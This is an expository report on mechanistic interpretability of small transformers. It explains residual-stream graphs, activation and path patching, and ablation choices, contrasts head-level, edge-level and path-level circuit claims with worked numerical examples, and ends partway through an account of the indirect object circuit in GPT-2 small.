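# Manually identified circuits in small transformers: what head-level and edge-level descriptions claim

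## Transformers as graphs of heads and connections

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the parts of a trained neural network produce its outputs. Most of the work concerns transformers, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models. Since about 2021, researchers have been picking one narrow thing that a small transformer does reliably, such as repeating a phrase from earlier in the text or choosing the right name to end a sentence, and tracing by hand which parts of the model produce that behaviour. They call the part of the model's computation responsible for its behaviour on a given task a circuit. Some descriptions of circuits only list components, while others make a stronger claim by also specifying which component feeds which.

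### Tokens, heads and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The same word can be divided differently depending on whether a space comes before it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the name Ralph, which is typically one token after a space and two, "R" and "alph", without one. People who build test sentences by hand therefore usually stick to words that form a single token.

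The model turns each token into a vector and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. In GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which much of this research uses, each vector is a list of 768 numbers. The sum of the two vectors passes through a stack of layers, each with an attention stage followed by an MLP stage. A final matrix then converts the vector at each position into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Exponentiating the logits and dividing each result by the sum of the results gives the model's probabilities for the next token.

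No stage overwrites the vector it receives. Each component reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. The running sum at each token position is the residual stream, and at any point in the model it equals

stream at position i = token embedding + position embedding + everything earlier components have written at i.

Attention heads are the components that copy information from some token positions to others. An attention stage has several of them working in parallel, and each adds its own output to the stream. At every position a head computes three short vectors from the stream, 64 numbers each in GPT-2 small: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at position i with the key at every position j up to and including i, and converts the matches into weights that sum to one. Its output at i is the weighted average of the values, mapped back to the full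 width of the stream. Up to a constant scaling, with x for the stream and W for the head's learned matrices:

attention from i to j: Aᵢⱼ = softmax over j of (W_Q xᵢ) · (W_K xⱼ)

output at i: W_O Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_V xⱼ

A head's queries and keys determine where it attends, and its value and output matrices determine what information it moves from there. Because these two parts are separate, a head can make a mistake that Elhage and colleagues noticed in very small models. A single head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The query and key matrices link "in" and "at" back to "keep", and the value and output matrices link "keep" forward to "mind" and "bay", so nothing in the head ties "in" to "mind" in particular.

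An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer transforms the stream at each position separately and moves nothing between positions. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) describes each MLP layer in the GPT-2 small architecture as a set of 3,072 units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the stream, passes it through a fixed curve, and adds its own fixed vector to the stream in proportion to the result. MLP layers have been harder to interpret than heads. Elhage and colleagues left them out and studied "attention-only" models of at most two layers, conceding that this was a major weakness of their work.

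In this report, "small transformer" covers models from those toy models up to GPT-2 small. A four-layer attention-only model that completes Python documentation falls in between. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, 12 MLP layers and 124 million parameters. It was trained on ordinary web text rather than built for a demonstration, but it is tiny beside current systems. Even GPT-3, from 2020, has 96 layers.

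### Every earlier component is a possible input

Since the stream is a sum, a component that reads it reads every earlier contribution to it. For example, head 9.6 (head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero) receives a total that includes the output of head 0.1, unless something in between has cancelled it. The model's code passes along only this total and never computes a separate connection from 0.1 to 9.6. But an experimenter can write the total out term by term, which turns the model into a graph. The nodes are the components, here heads and MLP layers, plus one node for the input and one for the output. Each edge connects one component's output to a later component's input. A chain of edges from input to output is a path.

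A head takes input through its query, key and value, so an earlier component connects to it by three edges. An earlier head that feeds the query or key changes where the later head attends, while one that feeds the value changes what information it moves. Elhage and colleagues call these connections Q-, K- and V-composition. They regard Q- and K-composition as quite different from V-composition, because the first two allow much more complex attention patterns than a single layer can produce.

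The graph of GPT-2 small has 158 nodes. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, give an exact count of its edges:

| Edges | How the number arises | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Head to later head | 66 pairs of layers × 144 pairs of heads × 3 inputs | 28,512 |
| Between heads and MLP layers, or input to head | 2,808 into heads, 936 into MLP layers | 3,744 |
| Input or MLP layer to later MLP layer | 12 from the input, 66 between MLP layers | 78 |
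| Any node to the output | 144 heads, 12 MLP layers, the input | 157 |
| Total | | 32,491 |

In GPT-2 small, a single head in the last layer has 432 incoming edges, three from each of 144 earlier nodes. The model's total edge count is usually rounded to 32,000, as in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023).

The number of edges depends partly on how researchers choose to draw the graph. Treating a head's three inputs as one reduces the head-to-head edges to 9,504. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) gives every component a separate node at each token position, which produces about 593,000 edges for the same model on one set of short test sentences. Conmy and colleagues describe choosing the level of detail as a step that researchers take before any experiment, so two circuits for one model may be drawn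 on different graphs. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) adds a third way of drawing the model, which separates every path from input to output. This allows the finest-grained experiments but is often impractical, because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

An edge in the full graph marks only a possible connection. The residual stream has 768 dimensions and each head writes into a small subspace of them, so what one head writes may barely overlap with what another reads. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, scored all 28,512 head-to-head edges of GPT-2 small from the weights alone and identified 1,051 (under 4%) as far more strongly coupled than is typical for pairs of their kind. These scores indicate which channels exist, but not which ones matter when the model completes a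 particular sentence.

Each component normalises the stream before reading it, by a factor that depends on the whole sum, so its input is not exactly a plain sum of earlier contributions. Removing one contribution therefore slightly changes how strongly the component reads all the others. Most circuit work, including that of Elhage and colleagues, ignores this effect.

### Swapping an activation between two prompts

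Finding out which components matter for a task takes an experiment, and the basic one uses a pair of prompts. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, works through this case. The clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", and the right next word is "Mary". The corrupted prompt is identical except that the second "John" becomes "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. The experimenter then runs the model three times:

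1. on the clean prompt, saving every component's activation, meaning the numbers it outputs;
2. on the corrupted prompt, recording the model's answer;
3. on the corrupted prompt again, but with one component's activation overwritten by its saved value from the clean run.

If the third run moves the answer back towards "Mary", the swapped activation carried information that distinguishes the two prompts. Repeating the third run for each component shows which components carry that information. This procedure is called activation patching.

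The usual yardstick is the logit difference, the score for the right answer minus the score for the wrong one. On sentences of this type GPT-2 small has an average logit difference of 3.56, according to Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, and a gap of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. Nanda's reason for preferring this measure is that parts of the model which merely favour names in general raise both scores equally and cancel out. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, add that probability, the main alternative, can overlook components that push against the right answer. They rescale the result so that experiments are comparable:

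effect of a swap = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

LD is the logit difference, always "Mary" minus "John". If LD is 3 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one, a swap that brings it to 0 scores 0.5, and a swap that restores it to 3 scores 1.

Activation patching finds only the components that behave differently on the two prompts. With the John and Mary pair, components that recognise English, or that register that a name should come next, do the same thing in both runs, so swapping them changes nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, show that the choice of second prompt determines which components patching finds. Pairing "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in" locates components that process the landmark, while pairing it with an Italian version locates those that register the language. Results from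 a single pair are also noisy. Nanda found that a fixed bias in GPT-2 small favours "John" over "Mary" by about 1 logit, a third of the total difference in the example. Averaging over the original pair and its reverse cancels this bias, which is why serious studies use many prompts.

The direction of the swap also matters. Putting clean activations into the corrupted run tests whether they are enough to restore the behaviour, while putting corrupted activations into the clean run tests whether the behaviour depends on the originals. If a model needs both component A and component B, restoring A alone does not restore the behaviour, but corrupting A alone breaks it. If either component is enough, restoring A restores the behaviour, and corrupting A has no visible effect because B is still intact. Heimersheim and Nanda also caution that restoring a late component can recover the behaviour by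 itself even when earlier components are essential, because its clean activations already reflect the earlier computation.

### What takes the place of a removed activation

Ablation means replacing an activation with one that lacks the task's information, for example by putting a corrupted value into a clean run. Removing an activation always requires a replacement, because later components still take some value as input, and a transformer has no neutral value that stands for "no output". Three replacements are in common use. A component's output can be split into its average over some set of inputs and its difference from that average on the current input.

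Zero ablation sets the output to zero, which deletes both parts. This usually removes more than the experimenter wants, since later components may depend on the average as a constant. Wang and colleagues also found the results noisy in practice. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) still uses zero ablation for its main measurements, then repeats them with averages as a check.

Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a reference set of inputs. This removes information that varies across the set and keeps information that is constant. For example, if a head always outputs a name, the average preserves the fact that the output is a name but not which name it is. The choice of reference set therefore determines what counts as task information. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same grammar as their test sentences but with three unrelated names. In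 every test sentence one name appears twice, and averaging over those sentences would have preserved that clue.

Resample ablation replaces a component's output with its actual output on a different input, which may be a random one or the corrupted partner of the clean prompt. Information that the two inputs share is preserved. Conmy and colleagues prefer this method because more interpretability projects have used it. They also cite a 2022 argument by Lawrence Chan and others that zeros and averages both take the model too far from activations it could actually produce. However, a resampled value also inserts information. For example, a head that should have carried "Mary" now carries "Alice", and later components act on it.

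Li and Janson call this second effect spoofing. For each head and MLP layer of GPT-2 small, they trained a constant replacement to do as little damage as possible on sentences of the John and Mary type. For the median component, the remaining damage was 11% of that caused by zero ablation, 33% of that caused by mean ablation and 18% of that caused by resampling. This suggests that under all three standard methods, most of a component's apparent importance comes from the value the experimenter inserted rather than from the loss of the original.

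The problem grows when testing whether a circuit suffices, because the experimenter replaces nearly everything else at once. Oskin trained a model with GPT-2 small's architecture, kept only the components identified as carrying a given prediction, and replaced the rest. The prediction survived in 33% of cases under zero ablation, 5% under mean ablation and 3% under resampling. Zero ablation did best for a poor reason. Much of what the other components write lowers the predicted token's score, and zeroing them removes that effect. The ranking can also reverse. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), which tests circuits in the Pythia models, zeroing most of the edges left the larger models with under 0.4% accuracy, while mean ablation left accuracies between 14% and 68%.

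An experimenter also has to choose which later components receive the replacement. Overwriting a head's output in the residual stream changes it for every later component. The graph also allows ablating a single connection, so that one later component receives the replacement, for example in its query input, while all the others receive the original. Overwriting the output for every component is enough to test a list of heads, but only ablating individual connections can test a claim about how the heads are connected.

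## What a set of heads claims and what a set of edges claims

Researchers can state exactly what they claim about a model when they list its heads, and what they claim when they list connections. A third, stricter kind of claim is about whole chains of connections.

### Claims about heads

A head-level description names a set S of heads and claims that the model's behaviour on the task will stay the same if all other heads are ablated. To test this, the experimenter runs the model on a clean input x and overwrites the output of every head outside S with an ablated value, such as its value on a corrupted input x′. The heads in S compute as usual from whatever reaches them.

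Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, give this prediction a precise form. Their version has four ingredients: a graph of the model, a set of important nodes, a distribution over pairs (x, x′), and a measure δ of how far apart two outputs are, such as the absolute difference between two numbers. With M(x) for the model's output, and M_S(x, x′) for its output when every node outside S takes its value on x′:

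unexplained effect = average over pairs of δ( M(x), M_S(x, x′) )

On the strictest reading, δ must be zero for every pair. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found this too severe for modern networks, because meeting it means listing nearly every node or shrinking the dataset drastically. They accept a small average instead, and report it relative to the total effect, which is the average change in output when x′ replaces x throughout the model:

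proportion explained = 1 − unexplained effect / total effect

A set with no nodes explains 0%, and a set with every node explains 100%.

During the experiment, the heads in S read the clean token embeddings, the freshly computed outputs of earlier heads in S, and ablated outputs from all the other heads, so their input differs from that of a normal run. Any earlier head in S can still influence any later one through the later head's query, key or value. A head-level claim does not specify which of these connections matter.

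The claim must also specify what happens to the MLP layers. In their study of the John and Mary sentences, Wang and colleagues treated only attention heads as nodes. Miller and colleagues point out that this makes the MLP layers part of the connections between heads. All twelve MLP layers stay active in such a test, so a good result means the listed heads are enough when every MLP layer is also running.

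A set of components can be enough to produce the model's behavior without including everything the model uses. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues illustrate this with a model that decides by majority vote among identical voters. With five voters, any three fix the outcome whatever the other two do. All ten sets of three would therefore pass the test perfectly, and all ten claims would be true at once, although the model uses all five voters.

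In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) make a different kind of claim about a set of heads. They copy the set's activations from a run on one prompt into a run on another, and count how often the model then gives the first prompt's answer. On John and Mary sentences, the smallest set in GPT-2 small that carried the answer reliably enough to pass had three heads, while Wang and colleagues' circuit for the same task has 26. These figures are compatible because everything outside the set keeps running normally during the transplant, so the three heads only have to carry whatever distinguishes the two prompts. Miller and colleagues add that signal restored in this way can travel on through connections outside the circuit, whereas ablating everything outside the circuit keeps it inside.

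### Claims about connections

An edge-level description lists connections rather than components. Conmy and colleagues define its test as a run on x in which unlisted edges carry their values from x′ and listed edges carry the sender's current output. One head can therefore send two versions of its output in the same run. Suppose the list includes the edge from head 0.1 to the query input of head 9.6 but not the edge from 0.1 to 9.6's value input. Then 0.1's current output helps determine where 9.6 attends, but 0.1 contributes its output on x′ to the information 9.6 copies.

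An edge-level description implies that the behaviour survives when the experimenter cuts every unlisted connection at once, including those between two heads that both appear in the description. Miller and colleagues note that two heads can each be important while the edge joining them is unimportant. They therefore object to how Conmy and colleagues, when comparing methods, converted a set of heads into a set of edges by including every edge between two chosen heads.

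The meaning of an edge depends on which components have their own nodes. If only heads have nodes, an edge from a head in layer 5 to a head in layer 9 includes every route through the MLP layers in between. A signal can pass through any combination of those four layers (5 to 8), which gives 16 routes, and cutting the edge cuts all of them. If MLP layers also have nodes, the same two heads are connected by a direct edge and 15 indirect routes, and a researcher can keep some and cut others.

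Arrows in a circuit diagram don't always represent claims about edges. O'Neill and Bui (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, draw their circuit for the John and Mary task with arrows from all the chosen heads in one layer to all those in the next. They explain that they include these arrows by default, so they are making only a head-level claim. They also use "edge-level" for a method that selects individual heads using evidence about pairs. For each pair of heads, they count the combinations of activity that occur on task prompts and never on corrupted ones. They then credit both heads in the highest-scoring pairs and keep the heads with enough credit.

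### Claims about whole paths

In an edge-level circuit, the signal may travel along any chain that the listed edges form. A path-level description lists the permitted chains themselves, each running from input to output. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues explain how to test one using a small model with two blocks. Block f₀ reads the input x, block f₁ reads the sum of x and f₀'s output, and the model's output adds everything together:

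G(x) = f₁( f₀(x) + x ) + f₀(x) + x

The input occurs four times in this formula, once for each path: straight to the output, through f₀ alone, through f₁ alone, and through f₀ and then f₁. Giving each occurrence its own label produces a function with four separate inputs:

G_T(x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃) = f₁( f₀(x₃) + x₂ ) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

On the graph, the same step copies every component whose output several components read. Each reader gets its own copy, together with copies of everything that feeds it, until every component has a single reader. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call this operation Treeify because it turns the graph into a tree. Each copy of the input is a leaf of the tree and belongs to exactly one path. If every leaf has the same input x, the treeified graph computes what the original model computes.

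To test a set of paths P, the experimenter feeds the clean input x to each copy whose path is in P, and the counterfactual input x′ to all the other copies. For the claim that f₁ makes no use of f₀'s output, only x₃ receives the counterfactual:

f₁( f₀(x′) + x ) + f₀(x) + x

The claim holds if this equals G(x) across the dataset.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give all unlisted paths the same x′. To defend this choice, they consider three components that compute the same function f, followed by a component that averages their outputs. If all three receive the same counterfactual, the average is f(x′), which the model would also produce on a real input. If each receives a different one, the average may not correspond to any input, which can disturb later components. Sharing one x′ also allows a description to omit both of two paths that cancel each other, and it saves computation because the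 experimenter can reuse intermediate results.

Copying a whole language model in this way is impractical, but measuring a single path does not require it. *IPE* (Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) tracks only the change that travels along the path. It removes the first component's contribution from the second component's input, recomputes the second component, passes only the change in its output to the third, and so on to the logits. Patching a single edge instead measures the combined effect of all the paths that include that edge. For example, if an experimenter patches the edge from MLP 0 to MLP 1, the altered output of MLP 1 reaches every later component.

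Path-level descriptions can also express claims that no list of edges can. Suppose component H receives 2 from an earlier component A and 3 from another, B, and outputs their sum, which two later components, C and D, both read. A researcher may believe that C depends only on the 2 and D only on the 3. An edge list that covers both routes has to include all four edges into and out of H, which also let the 2 reach D and the 3 reach C. The treeified graph has one copy of H for C and another for D. If the counterfactual values are zero, the first copy outputs 2 and the second outputs 3.

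### A worked example with two components

The difference between heads and edges appears in a model small enough to calculate by hand:

- component A outputs 2x;
- component B outputs 3x + w·A, where w is the strength of the connection from A to B;
- the model's output is A + B.

The clean input is x = 1. The corrupted input is x = 0, on which both components output 0. On the clean input, A outputs 2, B outputs 3 + 2w, and the model outputs 5 + 2w. The score is the output after ablation divided by the full model's output. This is the same rescaling as for logit differences, with a corrupted output of 0.

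Keeping both components and all their connections leaves the model unchanged, so the head-level claim {A, B} scores 100% for every w. If the experimenter cuts the connection from A to B, B receives 0 from A and outputs 3. A still adds 2 to the model's output, so the total is 5 for every w. To test the head-level claim {B}, the experimenter ablates A's contribution to both B and the model's output, which leaves a total of 3.

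| w | Full output | Heads {A, B} | {A, B} with A→B cut | Heads {B} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 100% | 5/5 = 100% | 3/5 = 60% |
| 1 | 7 | 100% | 5/7 = 71% | 3/7 = 43% |
| −1 | 3 | 100% | 5/3 = 167% | 3/3 = 100% |

The head-level score for {A, B} is the same in every row, although the components work independently in the first row, B adds to A's effect in the second, and B works against A in the third. A perfect score for a set of heads is therefore compatible with different wirings of those heads, and testing more prompts would not distinguish them. He et al. prove a more general result: a finite experiment can establish a claim about a mechanism only if its results distinguish the true mechanism from every mechanism that makes the claim false. Their clearest example is a pair of small networks, one with feedback loops and one a simple chain, whose outputs have the same probability distribution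 at a given delay after the input. No number of trials that only set the input and read that output can distinguish the two, but recording one internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

At w = −1 the connection from A to B reduces the output, so cutting it raises the score above 100%. The description still leaves out something that the model does, as it does at w = 1, so the higher score does not mean that the circuit is better than the model in any useful sense. Using the absolute difference as the measure δ counts this omission as an error. The output after the cut is 5 instead of 3, an error of 2 against a total effect of 3, so the proportion explained is 33%. The ratio also becomes unstable when the full output is small. At w = −2 the full output is 1 and the same cut scores 500%.

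In the {B} column, removing A entirely changes nothing at w = −1, because A adds 2 to the output directly and subtracts 2 through B. Cutting only A's connection to the output scores 33%, cutting only its connection to B scores 167%, and cutting both scores 100%. Someone who tests connections one at a time would therefore keep both, while someone who tests components one at a time would discard A. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues think it is reasonable to leave out such a cancelling pair, as long as the claim covers only the inputs on which the two paths cancel. They suggest that a component might learn to erase information that is irrelevant or harmful on a particular kind of text.

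### Which claims follow from which

A coarser claim can always be translated into a finer one. According to Li and Janson, ablating a component gives the same result as cutting all of its outgoing edges. A head-level claim is therefore equivalent to an edge-level claim that keeps every outgoing edge of each listed head, of the input and of any component that the test leaves running. An edge-level claim is equivalent to a path-level claim that lists every path made only of listed edges. These translations require consistent replacement values. If an experimenter fed a different ablated value into each cut edge, which Li and Janson consider and decide against, cutting all of a component's outgoing edges would no longer match ablating the component.

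In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, a source-level test takes an edge-level circuit and keeps every outgoing edge of each component that sends at least one listed edge. By the first equivalence, due to Li and Janson, this is a head-level test of those components. Passing it is evidence for the components, but the test does not check the circuit's particular choice of edges.

Being able to translate between head-level and edge-level claims does not mean that the truth of one guarantees the truth of the other. With w = 1 in the worked example, the head-level claim {A, B} holds and the edge-level claim that omits A→B fails. An edge-level claim can also hold when the head-level claim for the same heads fails. Suppose w is still 1 and we add a component C that outputs −2x and feeds only B. On the clean input, B receives 3 from the input, 2 from A and −2 from C, so B outputs 3 and the model outputs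 5. An edge-level claim that omits both C and the connection from A to B predicts 2 + 3 = 5, which is correct. The head-level claim {A, B} removes C but keeps the connection from A to B, so B outputs 5, the total is 7 and the score is 140%.

Even among claims of a single kind, adding components to a set that passes can make it fail. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives an example with two binary inputs and six components. The model combines the components with exclusive-or, which gives 1 when an odd number of them are 1, and its output always equals the second input. One component copies the second input, so it is enough alone. Two others both copy the first input. Adding one of these breaks the circuit, and adding both restores it because the two copies cancel. Li and Janson likewise show that adding edges to a circuit can increase its error under every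 kind of ablation they consider.

An edge-level claim does entail the head-level claim about the same components on a stronger reading, that the behaviour survives cutting any combination of the unlisted edges. A head-level test cuts only some of those edges, so it would have to succeed too. The standard edge-level test cuts all the unlisted edges together, which is only one combination. In the example with C, the edge-level claim passes the standard test but fails on the stronger reading, because cutting only C's connection to B changes the output from 5 to 7.

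### How many claims there are in GPT-2 small

Any subset of heads is a possible head-level claim, as is any subset of edges at the edge level. A transformer with 12 layers of 12 heads has 74¹² paths. In each layer, a path can skip the attention heads or enter one of the 12 heads through its query, key or value, which gives 37 options. The path can then go through the MLP or around it, which doubles the number to 74.

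| Kind of claim | Items to choose from | Possible claims |
|---|---|---|
| Head-level | 144 heads | 2¹⁴⁴, about 2 × 10⁴³ |
| Edge-level | 32,491 edges | 2³²⁴⁹¹, a number with 9,781 digits |
| Path-level | about 2.7 × 10²² paths | a number with about 8 × 10²¹ digits |

These totals include some duplicates. For example, an edge out of a component that receives nothing from the clean input makes no difference, so lists with and without it make the same prediction. Even so, there are far more possible edge-level claims than head-level claims. A set of 26 heads, the size of Wang and colleagues' circuit, can have up to 927 edges between its heads, so a single head-level claim of that size is compatible with as many as 2⁹²⁷ choices of internal wiring. Researchers who move from the heads to the connections need evidence to choose among them.

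Having more possible claims also makes it harder to say which description is simpler. Li and Janson observe that earlier work gives little guidance on whether a few densely connected components are easier to understand than many sparsely connected ones. They argue that the larger, sparser structure may be easier because each component has fewer relationships to explain. Their method penalises both the number of edges and the number of components.

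### Where a computation happens and what it is

All of these claims are about location. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues define localisation as finding which parts of a network matter for a behaviour, without considering what those parts compute. In the tests, the listed components run with the model's own weights, so an experimenter can measure a perfect score without knowing what any of them does. Researchers usually also want to say what the components do, for example that one head finds a repeated name or that a certain connection carries the position of that name. Conmy and colleagues treat this as separate work that begins once the subgraph is known, and *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) describes most circuit studies as following the same order.

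The worked example shows why a list of components or connections cannot express such a claim. Suppose A outputs 2x² instead of 2x. The two functions agree on the inputs 0 and 1, so every head-level, edge-level and path-level test on those inputs gives the same result for both. They differ only on other inputs, such as x = 2, where 2x² is 8 and 2x is 4. Similarly, a dataset containing only 0 and 1 cannot show whether the connection from A to B carries the value of x, only whether x is odd, or only whether x is positive.

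To test a claim about content, a researcher has to add to the graph a statement of which inputs a component treats alike. Causal scrubbing, a method published in 2022 by Lawrence Chan and others, tests such claims by swapping activations between inputs that should be equivalent under the hypothesis. Miller and colleagues give the example of a component that supposedly detects whether a number is even. If the experimenter replaces its activation with one from a different even number, the model's output should not change. In the example with w = 1, suppose the hypothesis is that the connection from A to B carries only whether x is odd. The inputs 1 and 3 should then be interchangeable. On x = 1, B normally receives 2 from A and outputs 5, but with A's value from x = 3 it receives 6 and outputs 9. The hypothesis about content is therefore false, although the connection belongs in the circuit.

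### Token positions and datasets

Any of these claims can also specify token positions. A researcher might claim that head 9.6 matters only at the last token, and the test would then also ablate its output at every earlier token. On a 15-token prompt, the 144 heads become 2,160 combinations of head and position. An edge can then connect two positions, because a head copies information between tokens. The size of such a graph depends on the prompts. In the GPT-2 small counts from *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, one name order of the John and Mary task has on average about 9,000 fewer edges than the other.

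Claims about positions work best when the prompts line up token by token. Li and Janson give the pair "Paris is a city in the country of" and "Paris is not a city in the country of". The extra word shifts every later token by one position, so an experimenter who resamples activations position by position would replace the activations at "city" in the first prompt with those at "a" in the second. The result would reflect this mismatch as well as the information under study.

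Every claim also depends on the dataset, including the inputs that supply the replacement values. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues show this on prompts of the form "The organization estimates that 40-", with numbers from 0 to 100, where GPT-2 small tends to complete a range. The model continues with a number 88.1% of the time. Ablating head 5.6 with values from a run where random noise was added to the input number lowers this to 82.5%, and the same ablation of head 6.1 lowers it to 83.9%. When the replacement values come from a prompt with a different number, the rates barely change, at 88.0% and 88.3%. They tentatively suggest that both heads help the model register that the token is a number, which is true in every prompt. A description of how the model recognises numbers should therefore include both heads, but a description of how it uses a particular number can omit them.

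An average over a dataset can also hide individual failures. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues allow the unexplained effect to be large on some inputs if it is small on average, and suggest using the maximum instead when rare failures matter. Hadad and colleagues use software that proves properties of neural networks to check that a circuit's output stays within a fixed distance of the model's for every input in a continuous region, which no finite sample can establish. They work with small image-recognition networks. They also define a similar guarantee that covers every replacement value the components outside the circuit could take on such a region. They find that circuits chosen from samples can fail under tiny changes to the input.

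## How heads are selected by hand: the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small has 2¹⁴⁴ possible sets of heads, too many to test. Researchers who search by hand work backwards from the model's answer. They find the heads that write the answer, then the heads that feed those, and so on towards the input. Wang and colleagues used this procedure in 2022 to identify 26 heads that let GPT-2 small choose the right name at the end of a sentence. In most later work on circuits, researchers compare their findings with this result. Wang and colleagues chose the heads partly by measurement and partly by judgement, in proportions that varied from step to step.

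### The task and the control sentences

Wang and colleagues call the task indirect object identification. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", John is the subject and Mary is the indirect object. They chose the task partly because a simple rule solves it:

1. Find the names in the sentence (John, Mary, John).
2. Discard any name that appears twice (John).
3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

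The sentences follow 15 templates, such as "While [B] and [A] were working at the [PLACE], [B] gave a [OBJECT] to". Each template also has a version with the first two names in the opposite order. The names come from a list of 100 English first names, and the places and objects from a hand-made list of 20 common words. Every word that fills a slot is a single token.

Each test sentence has a control sentence with the same template but three unrelated names, such as "When Tom and Alice went to the store, Kate gave the bag to". No name repeats, so there is no single right answer. Wang and colleagues knock out a head by mean ablation, replacing its output with its average output over control sentences from the same template. To trace a connection, they instead substitute the head's output on one control sentence.

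Across 100,000 test sentences, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56, scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and gave the right name an average probability of 49%. The first two figures compare the two names and ignore every other word the model might produce. *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), let the model produce its most likely continuation, which was the right name in 92% of cases on its version of the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) scored 300 prompts in a similar way and found an accuracy of 79.7%. Most of the failures occurred when the object given was "the keys". The model failed on 42 of those 45 prompts, against 19 of 255 for the other seven objects, and the effect persisted in new prompts drawn with other random seeds. A circuit selected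 by logit difference can therefore explain why GPT-2 small prefers Mary to John without explaining whether it produces a name at all.

### Isolating one connection

Overwriting a head's output everywhere mixes its direct contribution with whatever it does through later heads. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate the two. The sender is a head. The receiver is either an input of some later heads, such as their queries, or the final state of the residual stream, from which the model computes its logits. The procedure takes four runs:

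1. Run the model on the test sentence and save every head's output.
2. Run it on the control sentence and save every head's output there too.
3. Run it on the test sentence with the sender's output taken from the control run and all other heads held at their values from the first run. Record what reaches the receiver.
4. Run it on the test sentence once more, overwriting only the receiver's input with the recorded value, and let everything after the receiver respond normally.

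The result is the change in logit difference between the first and last runs, averaged over more than 200 sentence pairs. Holding the other heads fixed in the third run blocks every route from sender to receiver through another head. The MLP layers are still recomputed, so routes through them stay open.

### The heads that write the answer

Wang and colleagues began with the output as the receiver and tried each head in turn as the sender, at the last token of the sentence. Only a few heads in the final layers had a large effect. Patching 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 lowered the logit difference sharply, and patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised it. They selected these five because they stood out, without a numerical cut-off at this step.

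The three heads that helped the right answer attended strongly to the indirect object, with an average weight of 0.59. Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads copy whatever name they attend to, and called them name mover heads. To test this, they measured how much a head attended to a name and how strongly its output raised that name's logit, and found correlations above 0.81 across 500 sentences. They also passed the residual stream at a name token, taken after the first MLP layer, through the head's value and output matrices, as if the head attended only to that token. The head's copy score is how often that name was among the five tokens with the highest resulting logits. All three name movers scored above 95%, while an average head scored under 20%.

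Heads 10.7 and 11.10 also attend to names, but they lower the logit of the name they attend to. When Wang and colleagues reversed the sign of the output, these heads had a copy score of 98%, against 12% for an average head. Wang and colleagues called them negative name mover heads and speculated that they help the model hedge, since a confident wrong prediction increases the loss heavily in training.

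Zhang and Nanda found that ordinary activation patching detected at most one of the three name movers, across several ways of corrupting the prompt and measuring the result. They patched the whole output of one head at a time and counted a head as detected if its effect lay at least two standard deviations from the mean. Every head they detected was already in Wang and colleagues' circuit. They concluded that finding the whole circuit takes both path patching and extensive manual inspection.

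### The heads that direct the name movers

Wang and colleagues next asked why the name movers attend to Mary and not to John. Earlier heads could influence the name movers through their values, keys or queries, and Wang and colleagues ruled out the first two by argument. Influence through the values seemed unnecessary, because the copy scores showed that the name movers copy the token they attend to. Influence through the keys seemed unpromising, because the indirect object comes early in the sentence. A position in GPT-2 small receives no information from later text, so Mary's key cannot depend on the later repetition of John. That left the queries, which each name mover forms at the last token.

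With the name movers' queries as the receiver, patching any of four heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) markedly lowered the logit difference. Wang and colleagues again stated no threshold. When they patched all four at once, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". They named the four S-inhibition heads, with S for subject, because they reduce attention to the subject. These heads work at the last token and attend mainly to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51.

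An S-inhibition head could steer a name mover away from John by transmitting the name itself, so that the name mover attends less to "John" wherever it appears. It could also transmit the position of the first "John", so that the name mover attends less to that position whatever name is there. Wang and colleagues call these the token signal and the position signal. To separate the two, they ran the model on altered sentences and inserted the S-inhibition heads' outputs from those runs into a run on the original sentence.

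Replacing the names with unrelated ones in the same places keeps the position signal but makes the token signal useless. Swapping the first two names, to give "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bag to", keeps the token signal and reverses the position signal. Making Mary the giver in the original prompt reverses both. Combining these three alterations covers all six cases, and the table gives the average logit difference for each after the transplant.

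| Token signal | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A simple sum fits these numbers well:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × token

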